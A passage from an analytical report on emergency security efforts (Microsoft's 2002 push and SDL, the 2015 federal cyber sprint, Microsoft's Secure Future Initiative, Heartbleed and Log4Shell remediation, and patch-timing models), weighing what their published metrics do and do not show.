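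The three comparisons have different weaknesses. A new server version starts with few users, so researchers and attackers may look at it less. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons each cover the same product before and after a service pack, and outsiders may have found the easiest flaws before it arrived. Lipner and Howard thought it premature to draw firm conclusions from such small numbers. But all three counts fell by more than half, and the pushes very probably contributed to that.

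### The worms of 2003

Customers benefited only after they installed the improved software. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread around the world through a flaw in SQL Server that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. In August the Blaster worm infected large numbers of Windows 2000 and Windows XP machines, less than a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. Windows Server 2003 also contained that flaw, so more than 8,000 trained people had missed it the year before.

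Blaster therefore shows that the search for flaws could miss some, while Slammer clearly shows the problem of machines left unpatched. The push could do little about machines that customers had bought years earlier and did not keep up to date. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* noted that Microsoft was still issuing patches at full speed in the week it launched the new server, and expected no relief for several years. Lipner had told customers in 2002 that the whole change would probably take a decade.

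### How the push became a permanent process

According to Lipner's recollection in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company's senior leaders approved a permanent version of the work, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), in 2004. The SDL spread the tasks of the push over the whole life of a product. Lipner and Howard explain that developers should have been doing these tasks from the start, but the pushes had squeezed them into a few weeks.

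Under the SDL, a security adviser joins each product team during planning. The team makes its threat models during design, when the program's structure is still easy to change. Programmers scan their code as they write it and use fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed data to see whether it fails. A shorter security push comes near the end of development. Two to six months before release, a separate security team reviews the product, and if it finds a pattern of flaws, the developers must go back and address the cause. After release, the teams study each reported flaw and may change their tools or training as a result.

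By 2005 Microsoft was making the process mandatory for almost all software that handled personal data, connected to a network or went to organizations. It exempted products such as games for very young children. Engineers also had to take security training every year, because attackers kept finding new methods.

Microsoft's central security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. It thought penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a finished product, was a less useful way to find and fix flaws. The team believed that the earlier work had failed if testers found many flaws. The team was judging a process it ran, and Lipner and Howard describe this evidence as anecdotal.

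The gains from the Windows push lasted much better than those of most emergency programmes, because Microsoft changed how it built the next product. Lipner and Howard were still drawing lessons from the process twenty years later, in *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2023), but by then Microsoft was about to need another emergency programme.

### The federal sprint of 2015

On 4 June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had entered its systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) reports that the intrusion affected about 4.2 million current and former employees. Later that month OPM reported a second intrusion, into background investigation files, which exposed sensitive information on 21.5 million people.

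OMB, the White House budget office, announced a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint" on 12 June. OMB's *FACT SHEET* (2015) gave agencies four instructions:

- search their systems and logs for signs of known attackers, using information from the Department of Homeland Security;
- patch critical vulnerabilities without delay, working from the department's weekly scans;
- reduce the number of privileged users, such as system administrators, and limit what they could do;
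- require strong authentication, especially from privileged users.

OMB also told agencies to identify their "high value assets", the systems and data that an attacker would most want.

Strong authentication requires more than a password. Federal staff usually insert an identity card into the computer, so an intruder with only a stolen password cannot log in. Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, published the civilian totals in July in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*, and Defense Daily reported the results for individual agencies.

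| Users with strong authentication | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All users, civilian agencies | 42% | 72% |
| Privileged users, civilian agencies | 33% | nearly 75% |
| Privileged users, Justice Department | 26% | 83% |
| Privileged users, State Department | 21% | 76% |
| Privileged users, Energy Department | 8% | 13% |
| Other users, Energy Department | 34% | 11% |

OPM had strong authentication in place for 97% of all users and 100% of privileged users. The Energy Department did worst, and its share of ordinary users with strong authentication fell by two thirds. The fall could be real, or the department may have found more accounts when it recounted.

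Fourteen of 24 agencies met the target of strong authentication for 75% of all users, but this made some of them look better protected than they were. The Defense Department met that target although only 58% of its privileged users had strong authentication. OMB had also set a target of 100% for privileged users, whose accounts intruders most want because an administrator can create new users and switch off defences.

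Some of the improvement may have come before the 30 days began, since the "before" figures came from the agencies' last quarterly reports. Agencies could also raise the percentage of privileged users with strong authentication by closing some of the accounts without it. That would improve security, perhaps more than issuing more cards, but it would not mean that more people were using strong authentication.

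The rapid rise also depended on earlier work. A 2004 presidential directive had ordered a common identity card for federal staff and contractors, so the government already had a standard card and rules for issuing it. Many agencies mainly had to make people use it. The sprint sped up this work, but 28% of civilian users still lacked strong authentication when it ended.

### What the sprint left undone

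Agencies also had to report within 30 days on their critical patches. Scott's published results showed progress on login cards but did not give the number of patches installed, so the public could not judge progress on patching. Scott said only that agencies were working with the Department of Homeland Security to scan their networks for known critical flaws.

The follow-up plan, OMB's *Cybersecurity Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2015), came out in October. It required agencies to patch critical vulnerabilities within 30 days of a patch's release and to report any that remained open longer to a council of senior officials. It also set the next authentication targets at 100% of privileged users and 85% of others.

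Much of the plan concerned work that agencies could not finish in a month. They still had to identify their high value assets, which OMB now described as an ongoing task. The government was running old systems with thousands of combinations of hardware and software. The Department of Homeland Security was installing sensors across the agencies to list their equipment and programs more accurately.

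Koskinen had called complete inventories a lasting gain of the Year 2000 repairs, but fifteen years later agencies again needed help to find out what they owned. An inventory becomes outdated whenever someone buys a machine or installs a program, so even a thorough count soon becomes inaccurate unless people maintain it.

Old systems were harder to fix than missing login cards. A manager can order staff to log in with a card from next Monday and count how many do. To replace an old program, an agency has to find out who depends on it, pay for a new one, move the data and test the result. An old program may also be unable to accept a card. Scott wrote that "antiquated systems and processes are still pervasive" in government, and blamed decades of underfunding for the state of its networks.

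Philip Lieberman, who ran a security software company, told Information Security Buzz that the sprint was an "unfunded Federal mandate". Agencies had to do the work and act on the findings without extra money, and he thought the main purpose was political. His company stood to gain from more security spending, but Scott's own post supports part of the complaint. After agencies had done the sprint with their existing staff and budgets, Scott used the post to ask Congress to lift spending cuts and approve $14 billion for cyber security in 2016, an increase of $1.4 billion.

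Agencies were short of staff as well as money. The sprint's reviewers found that the vast majority named a lack of computing and security specialists as a major constraint. They also found that agencies had inconsistent procedures for responding to intrusions and recovering from them. Stronger logins would make some intrusions less likely but would not help an agency restore records that an intruder had damaged.

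In a survey of 54 senior officials and contractors, 52% (about 28 people) said the sprint had not improved the overall security of federal systems, according to FCW's *Experts split on the federal cyber sprint* (2016). The survey measured their opinions rather than the number of intrusions. Their view is compatible with the official figures, because an agency can greatly improve its logins and still leave attackers many other ways in.

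In November 2018, more than three years after the sprint, GAO reported that OPM had carried out 51 of GAO's 80 recommendations on information security, leaving 29 open. OPM had been among the best performers on strong authentication, the sprint's main measure, so that measure was a poor guide to how much other work remained.

### Microsoft's second programme

In May and June 2023 intruders read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the US government has linked it to China. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that the company's servers use to confirm that someone has logged in. With the key, the intruders could forge that confirmation and open mailboxes without a password.

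The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it long before. But the company had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after replacing them by hand led to a major outage, and its fear of causing another left a much more dangerous weakness in place.

In a report published in April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and found that Microsoft had drifted away from it. It also suggested that the company's leaders consider holding back new cloud features until they had made substantial security improvements.

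Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in 2024. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 work years. That is more than 20 times the effort of its 2002 Windows push. Microsoft called the initiative the largest cyber security engineering project in history. An earlier article, *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, had rejected this kind of claim because Microsoft had not halted development of its main products as it did in 2002.

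It is hard to say which approach is more demanding for a company. A complete halt is easy to see, and it prevents managers from quietly moving people back to work on new features. But much of what Microsoft had to fix after 2023 was in online services running all the time, and engineers could not clean up millions of accounts and machines in two months, even if they did nothing else.

The latest figures, from July 2026, all come from Microsoft's reports about itself. In Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the company lists these results among others:

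| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of users and devices with logins that resist phishing | 99.97% |
| Isolation of credentials between separate parts of the company's systems | 98.7% |
| Software build pipelines that cannot reach unapproved sources of packages | 83% |
| Unused applications removed | 1.4 million |
| Resources no longer open to public access | more than 732,000 |
| Critical and high-risk flaws fixed in open-source software | more than 550,000 |

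The work on logins is the closest to complete, and logins were also where federal agencies reported their clearest progress in 2015. Phishing uses fake messages or websites to trick people into giving away their passwords. Protection against it is useful but would not have stopped Storm-0558, which bypassed the login with forged confirmations. The figure for isolating credentials is more relevant to that attack, because isolation limits how far an intruder can get with a credential stolen from one part of the company.

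The large counts are harder to interpret. Removing 1.4 million unused applications closes many possible ways in and suggests how poorly Microsoft had kept track of them, but the figure does not show how many are left. Microsoft also patches about 3 million flaws a month in containers, which package a program with the software it needs. In the backlog model, that is the number of flaws fixed. Without the number of new flaws, nobody can tell whether the backlog is shrinking.

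Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Most of the listed objectives are therefore still unfinished after more than two and a half years. One of the longest tasks is to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break. Microsoft aims to do this for its critical products by 2029, and it advises customers to start with an inventory of where they use encryption.

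Microsoft says it has learned that defences last only if someone checks them continuously. It also reports building an AI system that examines a service's code, accounts and network together, and says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. Such a tool could make continuous checking cheaper. But the programme's published results mostly measure completed work, and they do not show whether intruders now succeed less often.

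### Spending before and after a breach

Kwon and Johnson (2014) tried to measure that kind of outcome in American healthcare. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* compared organizations that bought security measures before an incident (proactive investment) with those that bought them in response to one (reactive investment). The sample was 2,386 US hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, and the data ran from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

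The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how the rate of an event changes with other factors. Here the event was a security failure. In simplified form:

failure rate = baseline rate × e^(βx)

In this formula, x is the amount invested and β measures how strongly the failure rate changes with it. A negative β means that more investment goes with fewer failures. In one analysis, Kwon and Johnson estimated the cost of each hospital's security measures from average prices and the hospital's size. For proactive investment, β was −0.041, which gives a ratio of 0.960, or a failure rate 4% lower for each additional unit of investment. For reactive investment, the ratio was 0.998, or practically no change. A second analysis, which counted the measures instead of pricing them, gave consistent results.

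Johnson concluded that proactive investment was also more cost-effective. The opposing argument, which resembles Quiggin's "fix on failure", is that an organization that waits for an attack can spend its money on the weakness the attacker used, rather than guess which defences it will need and perhaps buy too many.

The evidence that proactive spending works better is weaker than those two ratios suggest. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% range is roughly 0.93 to 0.99 for proactive investment and 0.97 to 1.04 for reactive. The ranges overlap, so the data do not clearly rule out that both kinds work about equally well.

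The results also call for caution because nobody assigned hospitals at random to spend early or late, and those that spent early may have had better managers or more careful staff. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this self-selection, but it can't remove every such difference. The analysis also covers only breaches that hospitals noticed and disclosed. And the investments were products such as firewalls, antivirus programs and encryption, so the results provide little direct evidence about an intense month of patching or a two-month code review.

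Proactive and reactive work are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the data. Microsoft's 2002 push was a reaction to Code Red and Nimda, but it was proactive for buyers of Windows Server 2003, because engineers removed flaws before those customers installed the product.

Kwon and Johnson also looked at hospitals under legal pressure to improve security. For these hospitals, the model adds 0.032 to the β for proactive investment, raising it from −0.041 to −0.009. The ratio becomes 0.991, so each unit of investment is associated with a failure rate only about 1% lower. A hospital that has to satisfy a regulator may buy what the rules mention instead of studying its own weaknesses. However, legal pressure was associated with a much lower baseline failure rate in the same model, so the law did not make hospitals less safe overall.

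Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) later examined another possible explanation in the same industry. Some hospitals put security measures into real use, while others adopt them mainly for show, and this affects how much they benefit. A survey that asks whether a hospital owns a firewall would not distinguish between them.

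## Flaws in shared code: Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021

Microsoft owned Windows, so in 2002 it could order its engineers to stop and read the code. Nobody has that authority over the free components that programmers build into their own products. When researchers found serious flaws in two of these components, OpenSSL in 2014 and Log4j in 2021, a huge number of organizations had to find and repair their own copies, which many did not know they had.

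### Components inside components

A dependency is a component that a piece of software needs, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. Suppose a hospital buys a booking system. The vendor built it with a reporting tool, the tool uses a database library, and the library uses Log4j. The hospital has probably never heard of Log4j, and the vendor may not know that the system includes it.

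Fixes have to pass along the same chain. When the Log4j volunteers publish a fix, the maintainers of the library usually have to adopt it first, then the makers of the tool, then the vendor. If each takes two weeks, the hospital waits six weeks before it can start testing the update. If one of them has stopped maintaining their part, the fix may never arrive.

Such chains are very common. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Allison, 2025) studied about 4 million releases in the main public store of components for the Java programming language. Only about 1% had a known flaw in their own code, but 46.8% inherited one from a dependency. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025), which followed the dependencies of each component's latest release three levels down, put that share at 62.89%. Both figures probably overstate the danger, since a program may never use the faulty part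 of a component, but somebody still has to check whether it does.

There may be nobody to do that. *Drop it All or Pick it Up?* (2024) began with 227 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that used Log4j. Only 89 were active between 1 and 27 December 2021, the weeks of the Log4j emergency.

### What Heartbleed leaked

OpenSSL is software that encrypts connections between computers, including connections to websites whose addresses begin with "https". From March 2012 it had a "heartbeat" feature, which let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. OpenSSL did not check whether the message was as long as the sender claimed. If the sender overstated the length, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever was next to the message in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes.

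That memory could contain passwords, personal data or the server's private encryption key. Attackers could not choose what they received, but they could send requests repeatedly, and OpenSSL did not log them.

The repair was a simple length check. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues pointed out in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that ordinary websites did not need the heartbeat feature. OpenSSL switched it on by default, a practice Microsoft had begun to abandon for its own software in 2002. Administrators could remove the feature only by rebuilding OpenSSL.

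A Google engineer found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. It told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April. The Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently a day later. The developers released the patch on 7 April, after learning that two groups had found the flaw. Some large internet companies had received private warnings by then, but Cisco, Juniper and the makers of the Ubuntu operating system learned of it along with everyone else. Durumeric and colleagues thought this hasty disclosure had delayed patching.

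### How fast websites patched

Two days after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the million most popular websites and random samples of the public internet. They tested for the flaw without reading any private data, by sending a request that only a vulnerable server would answer.

The researchers had missed the first rush of repairs, so they had to estimate what share of popular sites with encryption had been vulnerable at the start. Their upper limit was 55%, because 60% of these sites supported heartbeats and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected (0.60 × 0.91). Their lower limit was 24%, based on an earlier survey. In that survey, 32.6% of sites supported newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had added at the same time as the heartbeat, and 72.7% of those ran affected software (0.326 × 0.727).

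| Time since disclosure | 100 most popular sites still vulnerable | Encrypted sites in the top million still vulnerable | All encrypted web servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At disclosure | at least 44 | 24–55% | not measured |
| 22 hours | 5 | not measured | not measured |
| 2 days | 0 | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| 8 weeks | 0 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Most patching took place in the first two weeks, and little changed after that. The true numbers of vulnerable machines were slightly higher than the scans showed, because the scanner wrongly reported between 6.5% and 10.5% of machines as safe.

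A few companies had a large effect on the totals. Ten networks held 57% of the vulnerable servers but only 8.6% of all encrypted ones. When several hosting companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day.

In a scan on 24 April, the researchers counted 588,686 machines that were still vulnerable, and 56% were devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras. Owners probably had no way to patch many of these devices at the time.

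### The keys that owners did not replace

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that matches its private key. Anyone who steals the key can pose as the site, even after the owner patches OpenSSL. The owner also has to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and ask the old certificate's issuer to revoke it. Without revocation, a thief can keep using the old key and certificate until the certificate expires.

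At first some people doubted that attackers could use Heartbleed to extract a server's private key. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, set up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to try. Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh* reports that someone extracted the key later the same day.

Durumeric and colleagues followed the sites and servers that were still vulnerable two days after Heartbleed's disclosure. Within a month, 73% of the servers had the patch, but only 10% of the sites had a new certificate. Of the sites that replaced their certificate, 19% revoked the old one and 14% reused the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

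Those were the slower owners, since the most careful had probably finished everything before the scans began. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, included the quick ones too. They found 107,712 certificates whose keys could have leaked. Three weeks after disclosure, 73% of these had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked.

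Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at certificates that owners had replaced because of Heartbleed, leaving out those that were about to expire or that the site replaced routinely. Even these owners had left 60% of the old certificates unrevoked. Some were valid until 2020, so a thief who stole a key in 2014 might have been able to use it for six years.

Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, thought many administrators did not understand that a new certificate achieves little while the old one still works. Revocation was also a manual process, and it fell sharply every weekend. Browsers have to download lists of revoked certificates, and CloudFlare estimated that the extra traffic from its mass revocation would cost about $400,000 a month. Many browsers still accepted a revoked certificate if they could not reach the list.

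Owners probably also replaced their certificates more slowly after Heartbleed because they did not know whether their keys had been stolen. In 2008, a mistake in the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL had produced keys that anyone could guess, so owners knew their keys were bad. They patched more slowly than owners did after Heartbleed but replaced their certificates faster.

Patching also had the advantage that outsiders could check it. Free online tools could test any site for Heartbleed, and news sites published lists of vulnerable ones, but nobody could test whether a key had leaked. An owner who had only patched therefore passed every public check. If an emergency programme counts only patched machines, owners may skip the follow-up steps in the same way, so managers need to list and count those steps separately.

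Skipping those steps carried fairly little risk for sites that patched on the first day. The researchers searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before its disclosure, and the earliest attempt they saw came more than 21 hours afterwards. But the traffic covered only some networks and periods. Sites that were still vulnerable on the second day had much less reason to skip the steps, yet nine in ten of them kept their old certificates.

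### An experiment with warning emails

Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues looked up contact addresses for the owners of machines that were still vulnerable, leaving out the devices. They randomly divided the contacts into two groups and emailed the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second group.

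The emails raised the patching rate by 47%, even though the flaw had already been in the news for weeks. Seventeen of the contacts answered a short survey, and all of them had already known about Heartbleed and done some work on it. They most often explained that they did not control the remaining machines or that their own scans had missed them. Seventeen replies are few, but they suggest that these owners needed to know which machines to fix more than they needed another general warning.

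### How Log4Shell became public

Log4j keeps logs for Java programs, recording events such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a contributed feature that let a log entry trigger a lookup on another computer. Log4j did not distinguish between text from the program itself and text from an outsider, so an outsider who got the right words into a log, perhaps by typing them into a login form, could make the server fetch and run their code. This remote code execution flaw, Log4Shell, gave attackers more control than Heartbleed, which let them read memory.

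The Cyber Safety Review Board reconstructed the following timeline:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| 29 November | Apache's developers begin to review code for a fix in public view |
| 6 December | Apache prepares a test version with the fix, without a security announcement |
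| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about an exploit, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0, earlier than planned |
| 14 December | Version 2.16.0 fixes another remote code execution flaw |
| 17 December | CISA orders civilian federal agencies to deal with Log4j within two weeks |
| 18 December | Apache publishes a flaw that can make a program stop working, fixed in version 2.17.0 |
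| 28 December | Version 2.17.1 fixes a flaw that requires an attacker who can already change Log4j's settings |

The developers wrote the fix where anyone could read it, as many open projects do. The board thought it reasonable to suppose that the security company had learned of the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. Brumley and colleagues had demonstrated a similar danger in 2008, but here the fix was visible days before users were told to install anything. The board suggested that open projects may need to warn their users as soon as they start work on a fix in public.

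The board found no evidence of attacks before 9 December, even in classified material. A company had seen someone use the flaw on 1 and 2 December, but this looked like a test of the engineer's own example.

A Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within two days. The board also feared that this could let the government exploit flaws before anyone had a patch. News reports said that the responsible ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba for reporting Log4Shell late, although the board could not verify the reason. If Alibaba was punished for telling the developers first, other researchers may hesitate to do so.

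### Four fixes in 18 days

Once the flaw was public, many researchers began reading the code and soon found that version 2.15.0 had not blocked every way to exploit it. A team that had worked through the first weekend to install that version had to update the same machines again four days later, and then decide whether to install two further updates.

The later fixes were much less urgent than the first two. Most teams could reasonably have left 2.17.1 for routine maintenance, but they had to understand each notice to know that. The board describes "patching fatigue" among defenders, who were sorting through advice from Apache, vendors, government agencies, journalists and social media. Some turned to CVSS scores, which did not measure how much a flaw mattered in their own systems. Users of the old Log4j 1.2, which had its own flaw, had to move to Log4j 2.

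Attackers moved faster than this. One company saw a spike in scanning less than two hours after disclosure, and on the fifth day CloudFlare counted 400 attempts per second. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) reports that CloudFlare blocked an average of about 19,000 requests a minute from 10 to 13 December. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) found that scanning peaked about a week after disclosure. Security researchers were also scanning, however, and their traffic looked much like the attackers' traffic. Akamai, which also carries web traffic, traced only about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious sources.

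### The search for Log4j

Apache had no list of the people who used Log4j, so organizations had to search for it themselves. Common scanning tools often missed copies deep inside other products. The board spoke to groups representing organizations that already had software bills of materials, which list the components in a product and should have made the search quick. None reported using them to find Log4j. The lists often left out version numbers, and their formats varied too much for a computer to search them reliably.

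CISA published a list of affected products on 13 December, with help from outside researchers and the Dutch government. Unlike the public list of medical devices with the Year 2000 fault, this list could in principle help attackers. But attackers were already trying the flaw on every server they could reach, so the list probably helped defenders more.

Where no patch was available, engineers blocked suspicious requests, stopped servers from contacting outside computers, or deleted the part of Log4j that performed the lookups. Some disconnected machines entirely. These mitigations gave teams more time, but later guidance superseded some of them, and teams had to redo the work.

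The Federal Trade Commission added to the pressure from CISA on 4 January 2022 by warning companies that it could take legal action if they failed to protect consumers' data from Log4Shell. The board heard anecdotal reports that the warning prompted a lot of repair work. Israeli officials attributed their quick repairs to having staff already assigned to critical infrastructure organizations.

*Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the makers of Java components took to update Log4j. It reports that 73% of packages moved to version 2.17.0 or later within three months and 95% within a year. However, these shares are based on 2,210 recorded updates, while the data covered 10,650 packages that had used Log4j at some point. Some of the other packages may have dropped Log4j or first appeared after the fix, but others must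 have stayed on the old version, and the percentages exclude them.

The study found a median update delay of 10 days when a package needed only a small change of Log4j version, and 109 days when it had to move to a new major version, which often requires programmers to rewrite their own code. Packages with frequent releases also tended to adopt the fix sooner. Teams that routinely keep their components fairly up to date have a smaller version change to make in an emergency.

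### What the review board found

Log4Shell was the first case for the new Cyber Safety Review Board, which published its report in July 2022. The board gathered evidence through interviews and written requests from nearly 80 organizations and individuals, who took part voluntarily. It acknowledged that in a 90-day review it had not reached makers of medical devices or home networking equipment, and that organizations outside the United States might have had different experiences.

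The review also had a conflict of interest. CISA's director commissioned it, and the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) later noted that CISA had supplied the board's staff and resources. CISA had also led the federal response that the board was judging. The report's praise for the agency may well be deserved, but it is weaker evidence than praise from an outside body would be.

The board learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure, although it had expected to find serious damage. It judged that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted.

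The burden of the response was easier to see. The 33,000 hours that one cabinet department spent on its own networks alone equal more than 16 people working full time for a year. Many organizations told the board that they had moved staff at short notice, often for weeks or months. This delayed the repair of other vulnerabilities, so weaker security elsewhere offset some of the gain from fixing Log4j. The board does not estimate how much.

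The board also reported burnout and warned that experienced people might leave the profession. That is plausible, because many of them worked through weekends and holidays in December 2021. But the board gives no figures for resignations or sick leave, so this finding is based only on what people told it.

The organizations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had practised emergency procedures, but few had done both. The board worried that each emergency takes money and attention from the inventories and training that would make the next one easier to handle.

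The board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have spotted the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no such reviewer. Apache's developers said that automated testing would have missed it. Durumeric and colleagues had described a similar problem at OpenSSL, which received almost no financial support even though most encrypted websites depended on it.

The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

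### Four years of vulnerable copies

Exposure to Log4Shell fell steeply at first. BetaNews' *Three out of four organizations are still vulnerable to Log4Shell* (2022) reports data from Tenable, a company that sells scanning software. The vulnerable share of the machines and programs Tenable tested fell from 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% by October 2022.

The article's headline is based on a much stricter measure, the share of organizations that had completely removed the flaw. Tenable found that only 28% had done so by October 2022, and a single missed machine puts an organization among the other 72%. The headline is also hard to reconcile with Tenable's finding that 53% of organizations were vulnerable during the study period. The share of machines is a better guide to how much repair had taken place.

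Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components, found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. The share fell to 13% in 2024. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) puts it at about 13% again in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, so the decline seems to have stopped. That year the share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 9% in the United States.

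Sonatype's 13% is a share of downloads, and SC Media is wrong to describe it as a share of active installations. An automated system that rebuilds a program every night may download the same old version hundreds of times a year. A forgotten server that has run since 2020 downloads nothing, so it does not appear in the figures. The download figures could therefore greatly overstate or understate how many machines were vulnerable in 2025. One estimate from December 2023 put the number of potentially vulnerable servers at about 125,000.

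Attackers are still looking for servers vulnerable to Log4Shell. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, recorded traffic to 209 internet addresses in India that hosted no services, so nobody had an ordinary reason to contact them. Attempts to exploit Log4Shell continued from December 2021 until the study ended in October 2025. Over time, a small group of recurring sources made a growing share of the attempts and disguised them more carefully. The study cannot show how often such attempts succeed against real servers.

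### How repaired systems became vulnerable again

In October 2022, 2.5% of the machines and programs Tenable tested were vulnerable to Log4Shell. Tenable found that 29% of these had been fully repaired before the flaw returned. Without these recurrences, the vulnerable share would have been about 1.8%.

Citing Tenable's findings, SecurityWeek reported that an organization can remove every vulnerable copy of Log4j and then bring the flaw back when it adds a computer, cloud server or container. Many companies create new servers from a saved template. If staff patch every running server but not the template, each new server will have the old Log4j. The same happens when a programmer copies settings that specify an old version from an earlier project.

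Staff therefore have to correct the templates, backups and component lists from which they build new systems, as well as repair the running machines. Sonatype recommends that companies block known vulnerable versions in their internal stores of components and stop any build that would add one. The company sells products for this, but the advice follows from how the flaw returns. Unlike a round of patching, a block also keeps working after the emergency team has left.

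Sonatype calls such downloads "unnecessary" because a safe version exists, as it does for about 95% of the vulnerable components people download. The label is mostly fair for Log4j but too harsh for some other components. For example, almost everyone who downloads one old Java library, commons-lang 2.6, gets a version with a known flaw, but moving to the safe version requires programmers to rewrite a lot of code. An organization may sensibly decide to use its limited repair time elsewhere.

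### What the low damage can and cannot prove

As with the quiet rollover in 2000, the lack of a disaster could mean the response worked or that experts exaggerated the threat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* points readers to researchers who called the impact overblown.

An invented example shows why a count of break-ins cannot settle this. Suppose there are 1 million vulnerable servers.

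- **Serious threat, good response:** attackers would break into 20% of unpatched servers, but owners patch 95% in time. Of the 50,000 servers left, attackers break into 10,000.
- **Minor threat, no response:** attackers would break into only 1% of unpatched servers, and nobody patches. Attackers again break into 10,000.

Both cases have the same number of break-ins, although patching prevented 190,000 more in one and nobody patched any servers in the other. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know what share of unpatched servers attackers broke into, which is 20% in the case with patching and 1% in the case without.

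Nobody collected that figure for Log4Shell. The board found no central record of break-ins, many organizations did not track them, and reporting was mostly voluntary. If just one victim in ten had come forward, the public would have heard of 1,000 break-ins in either case. Intruders who want to steal information also try to stay hidden, so some damage may have gone unnoticed.

There is some evidence of attacks on systems that owners left unpatched. In January 2022 the security company Sophos saw a wave of attacks on servers running VMware Horizon, a program that gives staff remote access to their desktops. IBM describes how Iranian attackers used Log4Shell to enter one such server, then stole credentials and reached the computer that controlled logins for the whole network. More than two years after Log4Shell was disclosed, SecurityWeek reported that criminals were still finding unpatched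 systems and installing hidden programs on them to generate cryptocurrency.

These cases show that the threat was very probably real for servers that anyone on the internet could reach. They provide little evidence about the risk to the many copies of Log4j inside internal programs, where an attacker first has to find a way to get text into the log. The urgent work on exposed servers was almost certainly worth doing, but it is impossible to judge whether all of the 33,000 hours were worthwhile without knowing how the department divided them.

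In 2014, researchers emailed Heartbleed warnings to a randomly chosen half of the owners of affected systems nine days before emailing the rest. If researchers had repeated that experiment for Log4Shell in December 2021 and recorded break-ins as well as patches, they could have estimated how much damage early patching prevented.

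## What hurried fixes break

Installing a patch early can cause damage because the patch may be faulty. Teams that rushed to install Log4j 2.15.0 soon learned that its fix was incomplete, but their servers kept running. Other patches have stopped computers from starting or opened new security holes. Even a security measure that works as designed can slow down the people who have to use it.

### When to install a patch

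In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues treated the decision as a balance between two risks. A patch is either good or faulty on the day it comes out, but nobody knows which. As other people install it they find and report its faults, so the risk of installing a bad patch without knowing it falls. Meanwhile more attackers learn to exploit the flaw, and the risk of a break-in rises. The rule is to install the patch as soon as:

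chance of a faulty patch × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from it

Beattie and colleagues measured the costs in administrators' time, and dropped the cost of installing where vendors had made it very small.

In a hypothetical example, recovering a server from a faulty patch takes 20 hours of work, and recovering it from a break-in takes 100. The chance of a break-in grows by 0.1 percentage points for each day without the patch.

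| Day of installation | Expected loss from a faulty patch | Expected loss from a break-in before that day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% × 20 = 3.0 hours | 0% × 100 = 0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 1 | 12% × 20 = 2.4 | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9% × 20 = 1.8 | 0.3% × 100 = 0.3 | 2.1 |
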